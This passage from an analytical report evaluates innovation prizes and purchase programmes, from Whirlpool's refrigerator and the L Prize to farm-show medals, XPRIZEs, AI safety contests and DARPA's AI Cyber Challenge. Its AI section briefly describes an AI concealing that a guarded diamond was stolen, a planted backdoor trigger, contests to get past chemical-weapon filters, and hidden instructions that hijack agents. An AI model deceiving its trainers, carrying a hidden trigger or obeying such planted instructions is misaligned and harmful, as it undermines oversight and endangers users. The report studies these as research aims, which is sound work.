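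Manufacturers can also lose some of what they have learned when a design changes. A study of memory chips found that experience carried over from one generation to the next in only two of seven cases. But experience did spread strongly between firms, including firms in different countries, so a funder's orders may make a product cheaper even if the original supplier fails.

### The Super Efficient Refrigerator Program

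In 1991 a group of 24 American utilities set up a company to run a contest for a better refrigerator, and committed over $30 million to it. They worried that the coming ban on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the ozone-destroying gases used for cooling and insulation, would stop refrigerators from becoming more efficient. Lee and Conger (1996) evaluated the programme for the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in *Market Transformation*.

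The winner had to build a refrigerator without CFCs that was at least 25% more efficient than the 1993 federal standard required. Fourteen manufacturers sent proposals. Whirlpool won in June 1993 with large side-by-side models that beat the standard by at least 29.7%, and committed to supply 250,000 of them in the areas the utilities served. According to EcoMotion, the utilities paid as the refrigerators sold, or about $120 each. *Super Efficient Refrigerators* put the expected savings at over 1 billion kilowatt-hours and the utilities' cost at no more than 3 cents per kilowatt-hour saved.

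Whirlpool had the refrigerators in production more than 18 months before the CFC ban took effect. A company representative said that many of the technologies were already under development but that the programme had brought them into production much sooner.

According to Whirlpool's *The spirit of winning*, the refrigerator could not cost more than models already on sale, but it often did in shops. About a fifth of dealers called the price an obstacle and said the refrigerator cost $150 to $400 more. Others saw little or no difference, and the comparison is hard because Whirlpool added extra features. Some dealers apparently charged more for the refrigerators even though the utilities were already paying Whirlpool an incentive.

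Lee and Conger couldn't obtain Whirlpool's sales figures, but participating dealers estimated that the refrigerators made up about 14% of their sales in that category. Each extra $100 in price was associated with a drop of about 10 percentage points in that share. At no extra cost, the refrigerators would have made up about 30% of sales, which is a good share for one product but means that most customers would still have bought something else.

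From 1995, Whirlpool offered a nearly identical "Energy-Wise" model outside the utilities' areas for about $1,500. BuildingGreen's *Whirlpool Discontinues "Energy-Wise" Refigerators* reports that the company later suspended those sales, citing poor market acceptance, but kept selling the original where the utilities had paid for it. This suggests that the subsidised orders had not made the design cheap enough to compete without a subsidy.

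There was little reason to expect costs to fall. Manufacturers had already made so many refrigerators that another 250,000 added little to their experience with ordinary parts. The cost of the new parts had more room to fall, but Whirlpool used its next improvements to cut electricity use by another 16%. A Whirlpool spokesman said the company could easily remove the efficient components once the programme ended.

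The programme did better at spreading the technology. In mid-1993 no major manufacturer made a refrigerator that used 25% less energy than the new standard allowed. By January 1996 shops could order more than 75 such models, all without CFCs. Frigidaire, the losing finalist, told the Los Angeles Times that it had put some of its own design advances into current models. But the evaluators found no clear effect on the market as a whole, because average efficiency in the main size class improved by about 5% a year both before the 1993 standard had any influence and after the programme began.

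Regulation had a larger effect. Energy use in that size class fell by 45% between 1988 and 1996, and almost half of the improvement came as the 1993 standard took effect. The programme may have helped with the next standard. A participant in the negotiations said the Whirlpool model was evidence that manufacturers could make an efficient refrigerator without CFCs at a reasonable cost. A funder can sometimes achieve more by proving that a safe product is possible, and letting regulators require it, than by trying to make it cheap.

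### The L Prize

Congress created the L Prize in 2007 to replace the ordinary 60-watt light bulb with an LED bulb. The law, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, offered $10 million for a bulb that gave more than 900 lumens of light from no more than 10 watts. The bulb also had to show colours accurately, fit an ordinary socket, and keep at least 70% of its brightness for more than 25,000 hours. The manufacturer had to be able to mass-produce it, but the law set no price.

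Philips sent the U.S. Department of Energy 2,000 sample bulbs in late 2009. After 18 months of tests, the department declared Philips the winner of the L Prize in August 2011, according to the department's *L Prize Drives Technology Innovation, Energy Savings*. Philips was the only entrant. General Electric and Lighting Science Group had said they were developing bulbs for the contest, but it closed before they could submit them.

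The contest guidelines did "strongly encourage" attractive prices, and set targets of $22 in the first year, $15 in the second and $8 in the third, after utility rebates. Svensson (2012) reported in *Rebates to cut price of $60 LED bulb* that the bulb went on sale in April 2012 at a list price of $60, which Philips discounted to $50 for consumers. Philips said rebates had always been the way to reach $22. A rebate shifts part of the price from the customer to someone else, but doesn't lower the cost of making the bulb.

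Home Depot was already selling other LED bulbs for 60-watt sockets at about $24, including one from Philips, according to Bangor Daily News' *Government subsidized green light bulb carries costly price tag* (2012). Philips said its prize bulb cost more because the contest required it to use 10 watts instead of the usual 12.5, give more light, have better colour and last longer. At the electricity price implied by Svensson's figures, the lower wattage saved a household about 40 cents a year, so recovering the extra $25 or so would have taken more than 60 years.

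There is no separate sales figure for the winning bulb. Philips estimated that the bulb and cheaper products based on it together sold enough in two years to save $51.3 million worth of energy, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *L Prize 60W Replacement Competition*.

LED bulbs in general soon became cheap. In 2013 the American manufacturer Cree introduced bulbs for as little as $9.97, according to LEDinside's *2013 Review* (2026). By early 2014 Philips (2014) was advertising a 60-watt equivalent for less than $5 after rebates. Today such a bulb can cost less than a dollar, according to EE World. LED bulbs' share of American sales of standard household bulbs rose from almost nothing in 2010 to more than half by late 2017.

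Ed Crawford, who ran Philips's American lighting business, said the prize put the company three to five years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. The claim might hold for some of Philips's technology, but it is hard to believe for the whole industry, because rival bulbs were on the same shelves at half the price.

Gerke (2020), in *Light-emitting diode lighting products*, gives the prize some credit for bringing the first viable mass-market LED bulb to American shops, but also points to utility subsidies and to efficiency standards that began phasing out old incandescent bulbs in 2012. The price of LED chips per unit of light had already been falling about 25% a year since the 1960s. The chips were the largest part of a bulb's cost at the start of the 2010s and less than a fifth by 2016.

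Gerke reports a learning rate of 18% for LED bulbs, based on prices that software collected from online shops every week or two. The underlying study controlled for brightness, brand and other features, but it calculated the learning rate by dividing the rate at which prices fell by the rate at which total sales grew. This method assumes that sales caused the entire fall in prices, an assumption Nordhaus warned against. LED chips had been getting cheaper for decades before anyone sold an LED bulb, so buying bulbs probably lowered prices by less than the 18% rate implies.

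### Paying for performance alone

The L Prize paid Philips $10 million regardless of how many bulbs it sold or at what price, so Philips designed its bulb to win the prize. To encourage sales afterwards, the law directed officials to aim to replace 60-watt bulbs in federal buildings within five years, but it let them waive the rule if the new bulbs cost too much. Philips therefore had no guaranteed order to justify a larger factory or a lower price.

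Whirlpool had a stronger reason to sell, because the utilities paid it for each refrigerator. But it earned the same payment whether the customer paid a $400 premium or none. The pneumococcal vaccine programme's subsidy similarly gave suppliers little reason to charge less than the price cap.

A funder can make a target price a condition of the award. The U.S. Department of Energy's SunShot Prize offered $10 million to companies that installed at least 5,000 rooftop solar systems at an average of $2 a watt before subsidies. A contestant couldn't meet that goal with an impressive but expensive prototype or by relying on rebates. But the funder has to guess what price is achievable, and if the guess is too low, nobody will try.

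Demanding too much performance carries the same risk. The L Prize also offered $5 million for a spotlight that produced at least 123 lumens per watt. LEDs Magazine's *DOE reopens L Prize PAR38 competition* reports that the department suspended that contest in 2011 to apply lessons from the first, then reopened it with the same technical requirements. In April 2014, no product on the market came close to meeting them.

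A newer version of the L Prize puts more weight on getting products into use. American-Made Challenges' *Compete in the L-Prize* lists $10 million of its roughly $12 million for manufacturing and installation. Another approach is to recruit buyers who care about price. *Super-Efficient Refrigerators for Apartments* (Nolden and Morgan 1996) describes a New York project that did this. The manufacturer's reward was the chance to sell to public housing authorities, a huge market, instead of a payment from utilities.

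### Which products to buy early

Early buying works best for small, nearly identical units, few of which have been made, because an affordable order can then double total production several times. If most of the cost is in parts that a bigger industry is already making cheaper, as with LED chips, waiting may achieve almost as much as buying. The funder's orders matter more if the cost is in assembly, testing or installation that nobody else is doing.

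For early buying to lower costs, the design has to stay stable long enough for suppliers to use what they learn. That could be a problem for an AI safety tool that needs rebuilding for every new model. Suppliers also have to pass some of the savings on to customers, which takes either a price clause or competition. Pneumococcal vaccine got cheaper mainly after a third supplier entered the market, not simply because the first two had made hundreds of millions of doses.

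Lafond and colleagues advise using demand to lower costs only where a product's history suggests it will work. A new product has no history, but a funder can create a short one by making a small first order on condition that the supplier reports its costs. If cumulative output grows from 100 units to 400, which is two doublings, unit cost should fall by 36% at a 20% learning rate but by only 10% at a 5% rate. The funder could notice that difference before placing a larger order. Following a burst of orders with a lull would help, because steady buying would make the effects of experience and time as hard to separate as they are in ordinary sales data.

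## Historical and experimental studies of prizes

A single contest such as the L Prize has no comparison group of similar inventors who weren't offered a prize. The best records for such a comparison come from English farm shows.

### Prizes for ploughs and reapers

From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a yearly show with contests for farm machinery. It published the list of prizes a year ahead, so inventors had time to respond. Over the next century they entered 15,032 inventions and won 1,986 awards. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, compared these records with more than 900,000 British patents to test whether a type of machine attracted more contest entries and more patents in the years when the Society offered prizes for it.

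If the Society offered prizes for machines that inventors were already improving quickly, the prizes would look more effective than they were. From 1856 to 1872, however, it followed a fixed three-year cycle, with prizes for tillage and drainage tools one year, machines for growing and harvesting crops the next, and machines for preparing crops and animal feed the year after. Invention is unlikely to have followed the same cycle by chance, so these years give the fairest comparison.

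| Change in the prizes on offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Entries, 1856–1872 | Patents, 1856–1872 | Renewed patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | +7% | +12% | Less than +1% | No clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | No effect | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +144% | +16% | +23% |

Renewed patents are those whose owners paid £50 to keep them in force after three years, which suggests that they were worth something.

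The estimated effects of gold medals are large but fragile. The Society often offered money alongside a gold medal, and when Brunt and colleagues account for the money, the effect on entries is too small to distinguish from chance and the effect on patents drops to 12%. The Society announced only 16 gold medals in the whole century, so the estimates for 1856–1872 must rest on very few of them.

In years outside the fixed cycle, prizes had no clear effect on patents. This is odd because, if the Society had been choosing fields that were already busy, prizes should have looked more effective in those years. Brunt and colleagues think the cycle worked better because it gave inventors longer notice, which is plausible, but they don't test this separately.

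A prize for ploughs might also just move inventors from reapers to ploughs. Brunt and colleagues followed people who entered more than once and found that they were no more likely to switch to a type of machine when it carried a prize. Their working paper concluded that switching could not explain the rise in patents, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), says that switching explains part of the rise.

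Some inventors may also have held back a finished machine until its prize year, or patented it only because they were about to show it to rivals. Either would make the prizes look more productive than they were. But the patent counts also miss unpatented inventions, and most entries had no patent.

### Money or publicity?

The prize money averaged about a third of the price of one winning machine, and manufacturers complained in 1848 that even a win did not cover their expenses and lost time. They kept entering because the shows were good advertising. A typical show drew about 100,000 visitors, and a winner could tell customers that the Society had tested and approved its machine.

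The entry records fit this explanation. Doubling the number of money prizes raised entries by 23%, but making each prize larger did not attract more entrants and may have deterred a few. Inventors seem to have cared more about winning than about the sum. The prizes averaged about £50, with a few as high as £500, so we can't infer from them how a company would respond to a $10 million prize.

The announcements also seem to have influenced inventors who never entered the contests. Among them, a gold medal raised the number of renewed patents by 36%. They had no chance of winning, but they may have learned from the prize list which machines farmers wanted. Alternatively, something else may have been drawing inventors to those machines.

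Evidence from the Crystal Palace exhibition of 1851 supports the same conclusion. The judges gave awards to inventions that already existed, so the awards could not have induced those inventions. In *Prizes, Publicity and Patents*, Moser and Nicholas (2013) found that after the exhibition, US patenting in the prize-winning technologies rose by 40% compared with other technologies on display. The result held when they controlled for earlier trends and patent quality, which makes it less likely that the judges had simply picked promising fields. They made a similar comparison with technologies that had appeared on the front page of *Scientific American*, and concluded that publicity may explain much of the effect.

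Publicity might therefore be a cheap substitute for cash, and a large purse does not reliably bring it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that looked briefly at the case for a large AI alignment prize in 2022, reported a weak link between a prize's size and its prestige. But the farm-show medals were valuable because farmers were ready to buy a better plough, and a medal is worth much less to a supplier whose product has no customers.

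### The longitude prize was mostly a grant

People who set up prizes usually cite the £20,000 that the British Parliament offered in 1714 for an accurate method of finding longitude at sea. In the popular story, a humble clockmaker, John Harrison, solved the problem and jealous astronomers cheated him of the reward.

Works in Progress' *Why innovation prizes fail* (2022) gives a different account of the longitude prize. For 23 years the Board of Longitude, which judged the prize, received only weak proposals, and its members rejected over a hundred without meeting. When the board finally met, it gave Harrison a grant from a separate budget for experiments, and it kept paying him for three decades. In modern funding terms, the longitude reward combined a large pull payment with years of push funding. The board later paid for surveys, instruments and astronomical tables. AIP's *Book Spotlight*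 describes the board as an important precedent for using expert panels to support useful knowledge.

In *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude*, Burton and Nicholas (2017) assembled data on the inventors of marine chronometers, the accurate sea clocks that Harrison pioneered. They argue that the prize drew in key inventors, that progress payments helped pay for the research, and that patents led inventors to publish their methods. In an earlier version, *Prizes, Patents and the Search for Longitude*, Nicholas (2015) reported that the timing of the payments had no systematic effect on entry or patents, and that patenting increased after the board's time, as clockmakers refined the design. Because this research covers only one prize, it provides weaker evidence of causation than the farm shows do.

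The quarrel over Harrison's reward was partly about proof. The law specified how accurate a method had to be, but the board and Harrison disagreed about how many trials would show that his clock was reliable and that other people could make one. Nevil Maskelyne, the astronomer who is the villain in popular accounts, wanted more data. He had also tested a cheaper method that used the position of the moon. Harrison received only part of the money in 1773, after the king took up his case.

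### Khan's case against prizes

The economic historian Zorina Khan thinks economists have been far too willing to believe in prizes. In *Prestige and Profit*, Khan (2017) studied the Royal Society of Arts, a London society that began offering premiums and medals in 1754 and that supporters of prizes often hold up as a model. The society refused to reward patented inventions, so an inventor had to choose between a prize and a patent.

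Most people with a valuable invention chose a patent over a prize. In a sample of about 2,500 awards, Khan found that only 15% were for inventions that could have been patented. Samuel Clegg patented a highly profitable gas meter in 1815, and the society gave its gold medal to someone else for a small improvement on it. Fields in which the society gave medals went on to produce fewer patents than other fields. The prizes mainly attracted people whose inventions the market valued least, a problem economists call adverse selection.

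The society also chose its targets badly. It was still offering premiums for spinning wheels in 1795, decades after factories had mechanised spinning. It gave an award for a red dye in the 1760s, found that the method didn't work, and gave another for a method that also disappointed. Its members complained that personal influence decided some awards.

The society gave Adam Scott thirty guineas for a plough on condition that he sell it for two and a half guineas. Scott patented it under another person's name and charged four times the agreed price. The society could only ban him from future awards and invite the public to copy the design. A modern funder who wants low prices could hold back some of the money until the product has sold at the promised price.

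*Going for Gold* (Khan, 2021) examines industrial fairs in Massachusetts between 1837 and 1874. Prizes there were unrelated to an invention's commercial success, and prize winners tended to come from more privileged backgrounds than patent holders.

An article in Works in Progress gives a more favourable account of the London society's rule. The society had little money and didn't want to pay for inventions that patents were already encouraging. It gave awards to one of the inventors of the lifeboat, and for a magnetic device that kept metal dust out of needle grinders' lungs and a machine that could replace the children who cleaned chimneys. These inventions saved lives but offered little profit. Most of them would count as failures by Khan's measure, which is the number of later patents in a field.

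Khan argues convincingly that the society's prizes did little for the Industrial Revolution and that its committees were poor at predicting where industry was going. But commercial success is the wrong test for a funder that pays for a product because the market undervalues it. Neither account shows how many of the society's useful inventions would have appeared without its prizes.

### Experiments on how to run a contest

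Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used records of 9,661 software contests to study how the number of entrants affected results. Adding rivals made each contestant try less hard, since each had a smaller chance of winning, but it also made an exceptional solution more likely. When nobody knew which approach would work, the second effect was larger, so crowded contests produced better winning solutions. For more routine problems, the loss of effort mattered more.

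The discouragement depends on a contestant's skill. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2016) studied 755 programming contests in which 2,775 contestants were randomly assigned to groups. Most people performed worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled performed better. A sponsor who wants one excellent answer can therefore admit many contestants, while one who needs several good suppliers should probably invite fewer.

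*The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (Graff Zivin and Lyons, 2021) describes a field experiment with a large life sciences company. Some contestants competed for a single prize, and others for the same total divided among the ten best entries. The single prize produced significantly more novel ideas, and the difference was much larger for teams than for people working alone. With ten prizes, a contestant can win something with a safe idea. However, a funder that wants a reliable version of a known device may prefer safe ideas.

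Sponsors must also decide when to let contestants see each other's work. In a computational biology contest, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) let some contestants see rivals' solutions while it was running. Those contestants improved on the best existing approaches efficiently but explored fewer new ones. This suggests keeping entries secret while it is unclear which method is best, and publishing them once only refinement remains.

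Random assignment makes these experiments better evidence of cause and effect than the historical studies. But contestants risk only a few days of writing code, so the experiments can't show whether a company would risk millions of dollars on a prototype for a one in ten chance of being paid.

### The famous contests

The Ansari XPRIZE offered $10 million for a privately built craft that could carry people to the edge of space twice within two weeks. Twenty-six teams together spent over $100 million competing for it, according to Brunt and colleagues. SpaceShipOne, which the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen financed, won in 2004. The prize showed that a private company could reach space, but Virgin Galactic, which licensed the technology, did not begin commercial flights until 2023, and they remain very expensive.

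The US defence research agency DARPA had more lasting success with its races for driverless vehicles. Nobody won the first race, in March 2004, in which the best vehicle covered about 7 miles of a 142-mile desert course. DARPA doubled the prize to $2 million and ran the race again in October 2005. Five vehicles finished, and Stanford University's came first. Several of the leading engineers later joined Google's self-driving car project.

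The challenge succeeded partly because DARPA could repeat the race and anybody could see whether a car had crossed the finish line. But public money had supported university robotics for decades before the first race. Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) mention the challenge in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* as an example of government support for academic research on cars. The challenge's success is therefore evidence for adding a prize to push funding, not for using a prize alone.

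The Google Lunar XPRIZE offered $30 million, including $20 million for the first private team to land a rover on the moon, drive it 500 metres and send back video. Its organisers extended the deadline several times and closed the competition in 2018 without a winner. The teams had to raise the money for a launch years before they could hope to be paid. One of them, Israel's SpaceIL, launched a lander in 2019, but it crashed. The first private lander to touch down softly, in 2024, was carrying instruments for NASA under a contract.

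Two other XPRIZEs ended badly for different reasons. One offered $10 million for rapid sequencing of human genomes, but the organisers cancelled it in 2013 because companies were already making sequencing fast and cheap. The other offered $10 million for a portable medical device that families could use to diagnose more than a dozen conditions. The device had to be both accurate and easy to use, which is harder to judge than whether a team has crossed a finish line. In 2017 the organisers decided that no finalist had met every requirement, so they withheld the full grand prize and paid the top team $2.5 million. Enforcing the requirements protects a sponsor from paying for a product that doesn't work, but future contestants will remember that a team can come first and not receive the advertised sum.

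The $100 million XPRIZE for carbon removal, funded by the Musk Foundation, overlapped with Frontier's purchases. Finalists had to remove 1,000 tons of carbon dioxide in a year and show how they could grow. In April 2025 the $50 million grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on small farms in India. Vaulted Deep, which sells to Frontier's buyers, won $8 million. Planetary and 44.01, two more of Frontier's suppliers, also won awards. The founders had a prize, purchase contracts and private investors at the same time, so nobody can say which of these led to the projects. The prize had one advantage over an offtake agreement in that it paid smaller sums to 15 teams in 2022, when most had little to sell.

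### Why team spending is a poor measure of success

The teams competing for the Ansari X Prize together spent ten times the purse, and supporters of prizes describe this as ten dollars of research for every dollar the sponsor offered. The ratio shows that a prize can get people to work hard, but it doesn't measure whether the work was worth doing.

Suppose a sponsor offers a $10 million prize for an invention worth $60 million to society, and each team spends $5 million for a 20% chance of success. With five teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, so the expected benefit is about $40 million. The teams spend $25 million, which leaves a net gain of about $15 million. With twenty teams, the chance rises to 99%, but they spend $100 million, for a net loss of about $41 million. These figures leave out the prize money because it only moves from the sponsor to the winner. Going from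 five teams to twenty raises the ratio of spending to prize money from 2.5 to 10 but turns a gain into a loss.

If the same invention were worth $500 million, twenty teams would be the better choice, with a gain of $394 million instead of $311 million. The ratio would still be 10. To judge whether a contest was worthwhile, a sponsor needs to know what the invention is worth and how much each extra team adds to the chance of getting it. The example leaves out that the losing teams' work may also be useful elsewhere.

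Losing entries can matter to a philanthropist even when other people fund them. Engineers who spend three years on a losing entry could have done something else, and in a small field they may be the same people the philanthropist wants for other projects. The prize also doesn't cause all the spending. Allen put more than $20 million into SpaceShipOne, over twice what it could win, so he must have had reasons besides the prize money.

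### Why famous winners mislead

Sponsors tend to learn about prizes from the successful ones, but most prizes never become famous. Between 1754 and 1782 the Royal Society of Arts proposed nearly 6,000 premiums and paid about a third of them. Most of the offers attracted no claims. By value, the society paid only 19%, or £28,000 of £150,000, although the larger figure includes some unclaimed offers more than once because the society repeated them.

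Studying only the paid premiums would overstate how often prizes find a winner. The longitude reward can mislead in the same way, because other countries had earlier offered longitude prizes without success. An unclaimed prize costs the sponsor less than a failed grant, but it still takes up the time of everyone who tried to win it, and a funder may wait years before learning that the approach has failed.

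### When prizes work

Supporters and sceptics of prizes agree that prizes work best when people already have some idea how to solve the problem and the remaining work is to make a method practical. Newton said of the early longitude proposals that they were "true in the theory, but difficult to execute". Works in Progress compares the longitude problem with predicting the shapes of proteins. Since 1994, researchers have tested their prediction methods against each other in a regular contest called CASP, which has no large cash prize. The methods have improved dramatically because everyone works on the same well-defined problem and can see who is ahead.

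A prize also needs a test that contestants trust, and a good test can cost more than the prize. The Royal Agricultural Society awarded an average of about £146 in cash at each show, but in 1878 it estimated that its trials cost £2,000 a year. It tested reapers on working farms at harvest time and built an instrument to measure how hard horses had to pull each plough. In 1877 its judges withheld the gold medal for sheaf-binding machines because none worked well enough, including the one from McCormick, the leading American maker. McCormick won the next year with an improved machine. The expense of the trials eventually forced the Society to run fewer contests.

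Contestants need a way to pay for their work before they win, as Harrison's grants and the failed moon race show. They also need some reward beyond the prize money. Khan notes that great inventors mostly stayed out of prize contests unless they wanted advertising or help selling a product. Brunt and colleagues likewise found that prizes worked alongside patents, because a farm-machine maker could win a medal and then profit from sales.

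Even a well-designed prize can take a long time to be won. In 2014 the British government funded a new Longitude Prize of £8 million for a quick and affordable test that would help doctors avoid prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. A test for urinary infections won it ten years later, in 2024. Health services still had to decide whether to buy the test.

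## Results of prizes in AI safety and security

Most AI safety contests have paid out no more than the annual cost of a small research team. The large exception is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which offered about $30 million for software that finds and repairs security flaws. It also has far better cost records than the others.

### Contests that relied on expert opinion

In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge. This means getting an AI system to report information it has even when its trainers can't check the answer. In the contest's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI may have inferred that the diamond is gone, but trainers who rely on the camera would reward it for reporting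 that the diamond is safe.

Entrants had to propose a training method that would produce the honest answer, and the center's researchers tried to think of a case where it would fail. They received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, in 32 prizes of up to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Nobody solved the problem. The center published the main types of proposal with its objections to them, then moved on to a different approach, looking for signs that a model's answer has an unusual internal cause. Other researchers have since trained models to make deliberate errors, to test methods for drawing out the truth. That work grew out of the original research question and probably would have happened without the prizes.

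Rethink Priorities warned that contestants need to know what a winning entry requires, and that "these five alignment researchers think your proposal will work" isn't a good enough criterion. It credited the point to Mark Xu, who co-wrote the report behind the Alignment Research Center's contest. It also reported that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, had found from its earlier contests that researchers were much more likely to enter if the topic was already part of mainstream research.

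The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition, which closed in early 2025, offered $250,000 in prizes for benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on AI models. Academics were already writing papers about benchmarks. Judges chose eight winners, three of which received $50,000 each. One of those three was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises that the American and British government AI institutes used to test new models before release. Another was AgentDojo, which measures whether instructions hidden in an email or web page can hijack an AI agent. The American institute built on AgentDojo for its own tests.

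The judges' choice was a matter of opinion, but the winning entries were finished products that anybody could run. Researchers had published both benchmarks months before the awards, however, and at least some of them would have done so for the paper alone. SafeBench may mostly have rewarded good work after it was done.

The AI company Martian has offered $1 million for work on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, with a focus on how they write code. Applications closed in February 2026. Martian combined awards for completed work with grants for promising ideas, which help researchers who can't afford to wait for a prize. It described broad aims such as reliability and transparency instead of setting a test that entries had to pass, so the judges have to decide what counts as fundamental progress.

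### Contests with a measurable result

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022–23 was a contest to find tasks that language models get worse at as they grow larger. Such tasks could give early warning of problems that more training would not fix. Entrants submitted sets of questions, and the organisers ran them on models of different sizes from several companies. A panel judged how important and surprising the results were. The organisers offered $250,000, including a top prize of $100,000. They received more than 90 entries and gave 11 third prizes of $5,000 each, but no first or second prize.

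It was easy to measure which tasks larger models did worse on, as the prize required, but on most of them the pattern didn't last. Google researchers soon tried the 11 winning tasks on a larger model and found that performance still got steadily worse on only four. On six others, it fell and then recovered. GPT-4 later got full marks on one of the winning tasks, which asks whether a bet was wise when the outcome was unlucky. The tasks are still useful as examples of how a trend can reverse, though the sponsors had hoped for something else.

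The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 contest to find the hidden trigger in a model that anyone could download. The sponsors had planted the trigger, so they could check entries immediately. However, a method that finds a deliberately planted trigger could miss dangerous behaviour that arises by accident in training.

Contests to break a safeguard have the advantage of testing the real product. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past filters that stop its model from answering dangerous questions about chemical weapons. More than 300 people tried, four got past the filters on all eight test questions, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. It released a version of the filters with a new model that May. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a larger contest that spring in which people made 1.8 million attempts to hijack AI agents. More than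 60,000 attempts succeeded, and the organisers turned the strongest attacks into a benchmark. Such contests are good at finding weaknesses in safeguards, but the work of building better safeguards is left to others.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA opened the AI Cyber Challenge in 2023 with the US health research agency ARPA-H. Contestants had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* puts the total prize money at $30.5 million, while Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) puts it at $29.5 million.

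Much of this money reached teams before the final. DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each to start work. After the semifinal in August 2024, seven of the 42 entrants received $2 million each, according to DARPA (2024). These finalists had enough money to keep going, whereas contestants in the failed moon race had to find their own for years. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each finalist also received $85,000 in computing and $50,000 in credits for AI models to use in the final.

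Their study is the most detailed account of the contest, written with access to the complete competition database. It isn't an outside evaluation, because many of its authors belonged to the winning team and several worked for the company that ran the contest.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl. They gave the most points for whatever would save a programmer the most work. A system earned up to 2 points for proving that a flaw existed with an input that made the program misbehave, and up to 6 for a patch that fixed the flaw without breaking anything else. It could earn up to 7 more for correctly grouping its findings into one report, or lose up to 7 for grouping them incorrectly. Later submissions earned fewer points.

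The semifinal exposed a mistake in the scoring rules. A team could score for a patch only if its own system had first proved that the flaw existed, which penalised systems that were better at repair than at discovery. For the final, the organisers tested patches against proofs from every team. They also held three unscored practice rounds. A funder that runs a contest in stages can correct a bad rule before awarding most of the money.

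The final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran for about 143 hours in the summer of 2025. The teams together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal, according to *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The two rounds used different programs and flaws, so better systems may not explain the whole increase.

The table shows the finalists' results. The patch counts and the cost per correct patch are calculated from the spending and accuracy figures that Zhang and colleagues report.

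| Team | Final score | Spending in the final | Correct patches | Cost per correct patch | Final prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | $103,300 | 31 of 37 | $3,300 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | $39,600 | 19 of 24 | $2,100 | $3 million |
| Theori | 210.7 | $31,800 | 20 of 63 | $1,600 | $1.5 million |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | $75,400 | 14 of 60 | $5,400 | None |
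| Shellphish | 135.9 | $57,800 | 11 of 11 | $5,300 | None |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | $39,800 | 3 of 4 | $13,300 | None |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | $7,800 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 | None |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between scores to reliability. One program, Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once built, and the systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stopped scoring at around that point. Lacrosse's main computer ran out of memory early on. 42-b3yond-6ug lost most of its patch points because of a fault in how its system submitted its work. Rewarding reliability is sensible for a buyer who wants a tool that works unattended, but it makes the ranking a poor guide for a funder who wants to know which research idea is best.

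Zhang and colleagues also ran ordinary tools on the same 63 flaws after the contest. Fuzzing, an old technique that feeds a program altered inputs until one makes it crash, found 34 of them. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, correctly repaired 33 when the researchers gave it the input that caused the crash. The tests took place in ideal conditions, without the crowded schedule that broke several contestants' systems, but the researchers still concluded that a system which applied ordinary techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, which is a better measure of what they added than their total of 54.

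### What a repair cost

DARPA announced that teams had spent an average of about $152 per competition task. The slides in Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* define a task as any successful submission, so a correct assessment of someone else's bug report counted as one task, just as a working patch did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* therefore misreported the figure as the average cost of finding and patching a flaw.

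Total spending was $359,000, according to the slides. That is about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws that at least one team patched, or 55 times the advertised figure. This overestimates what a user would pay, because seven teams were working on the same flaws and a user would run only one system. The costs in the table, mostly between $1,600 and $5,400, are a better guide.

Even DARPA's $152 figure is hard to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply about 430 correct submissions of all kinds after duplicates are removed, or more than $800 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates or left out some spending.

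These figures exclude the cost of building the systems. According to Microsoft's *From research to reality*, Team Atlanta used more than 100 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) on a single OpenAI model during the contest. The team spent only $6,600 on OpenAI's models in the final, so it must have used most of those tokens before then.

The figures also leave out the cost of checking a patch. Theori's system was the cheapest per correct patch, but two thirds of its patches were wrong. If checking each patch takes more than about $260 of a programmer's time, Trail of Bits' system becomes the cheaper of the two. Claude Code's repairs cost Zhang and colleagues only $120 in model fees, but an expert needed a week to check them. Of the patches that passed every automatic test, 38% were wrong. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what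 the program did.

The contest penalised inaccuracy lightly. A system that was right half the time lost 6% of its points. The penalty still dropped Theori from second place to third, which cost it $1.5 million. A volunteer who had to read all 63 of Theori's patches might have wanted a harsher penalty.

### From contest entries to working tools

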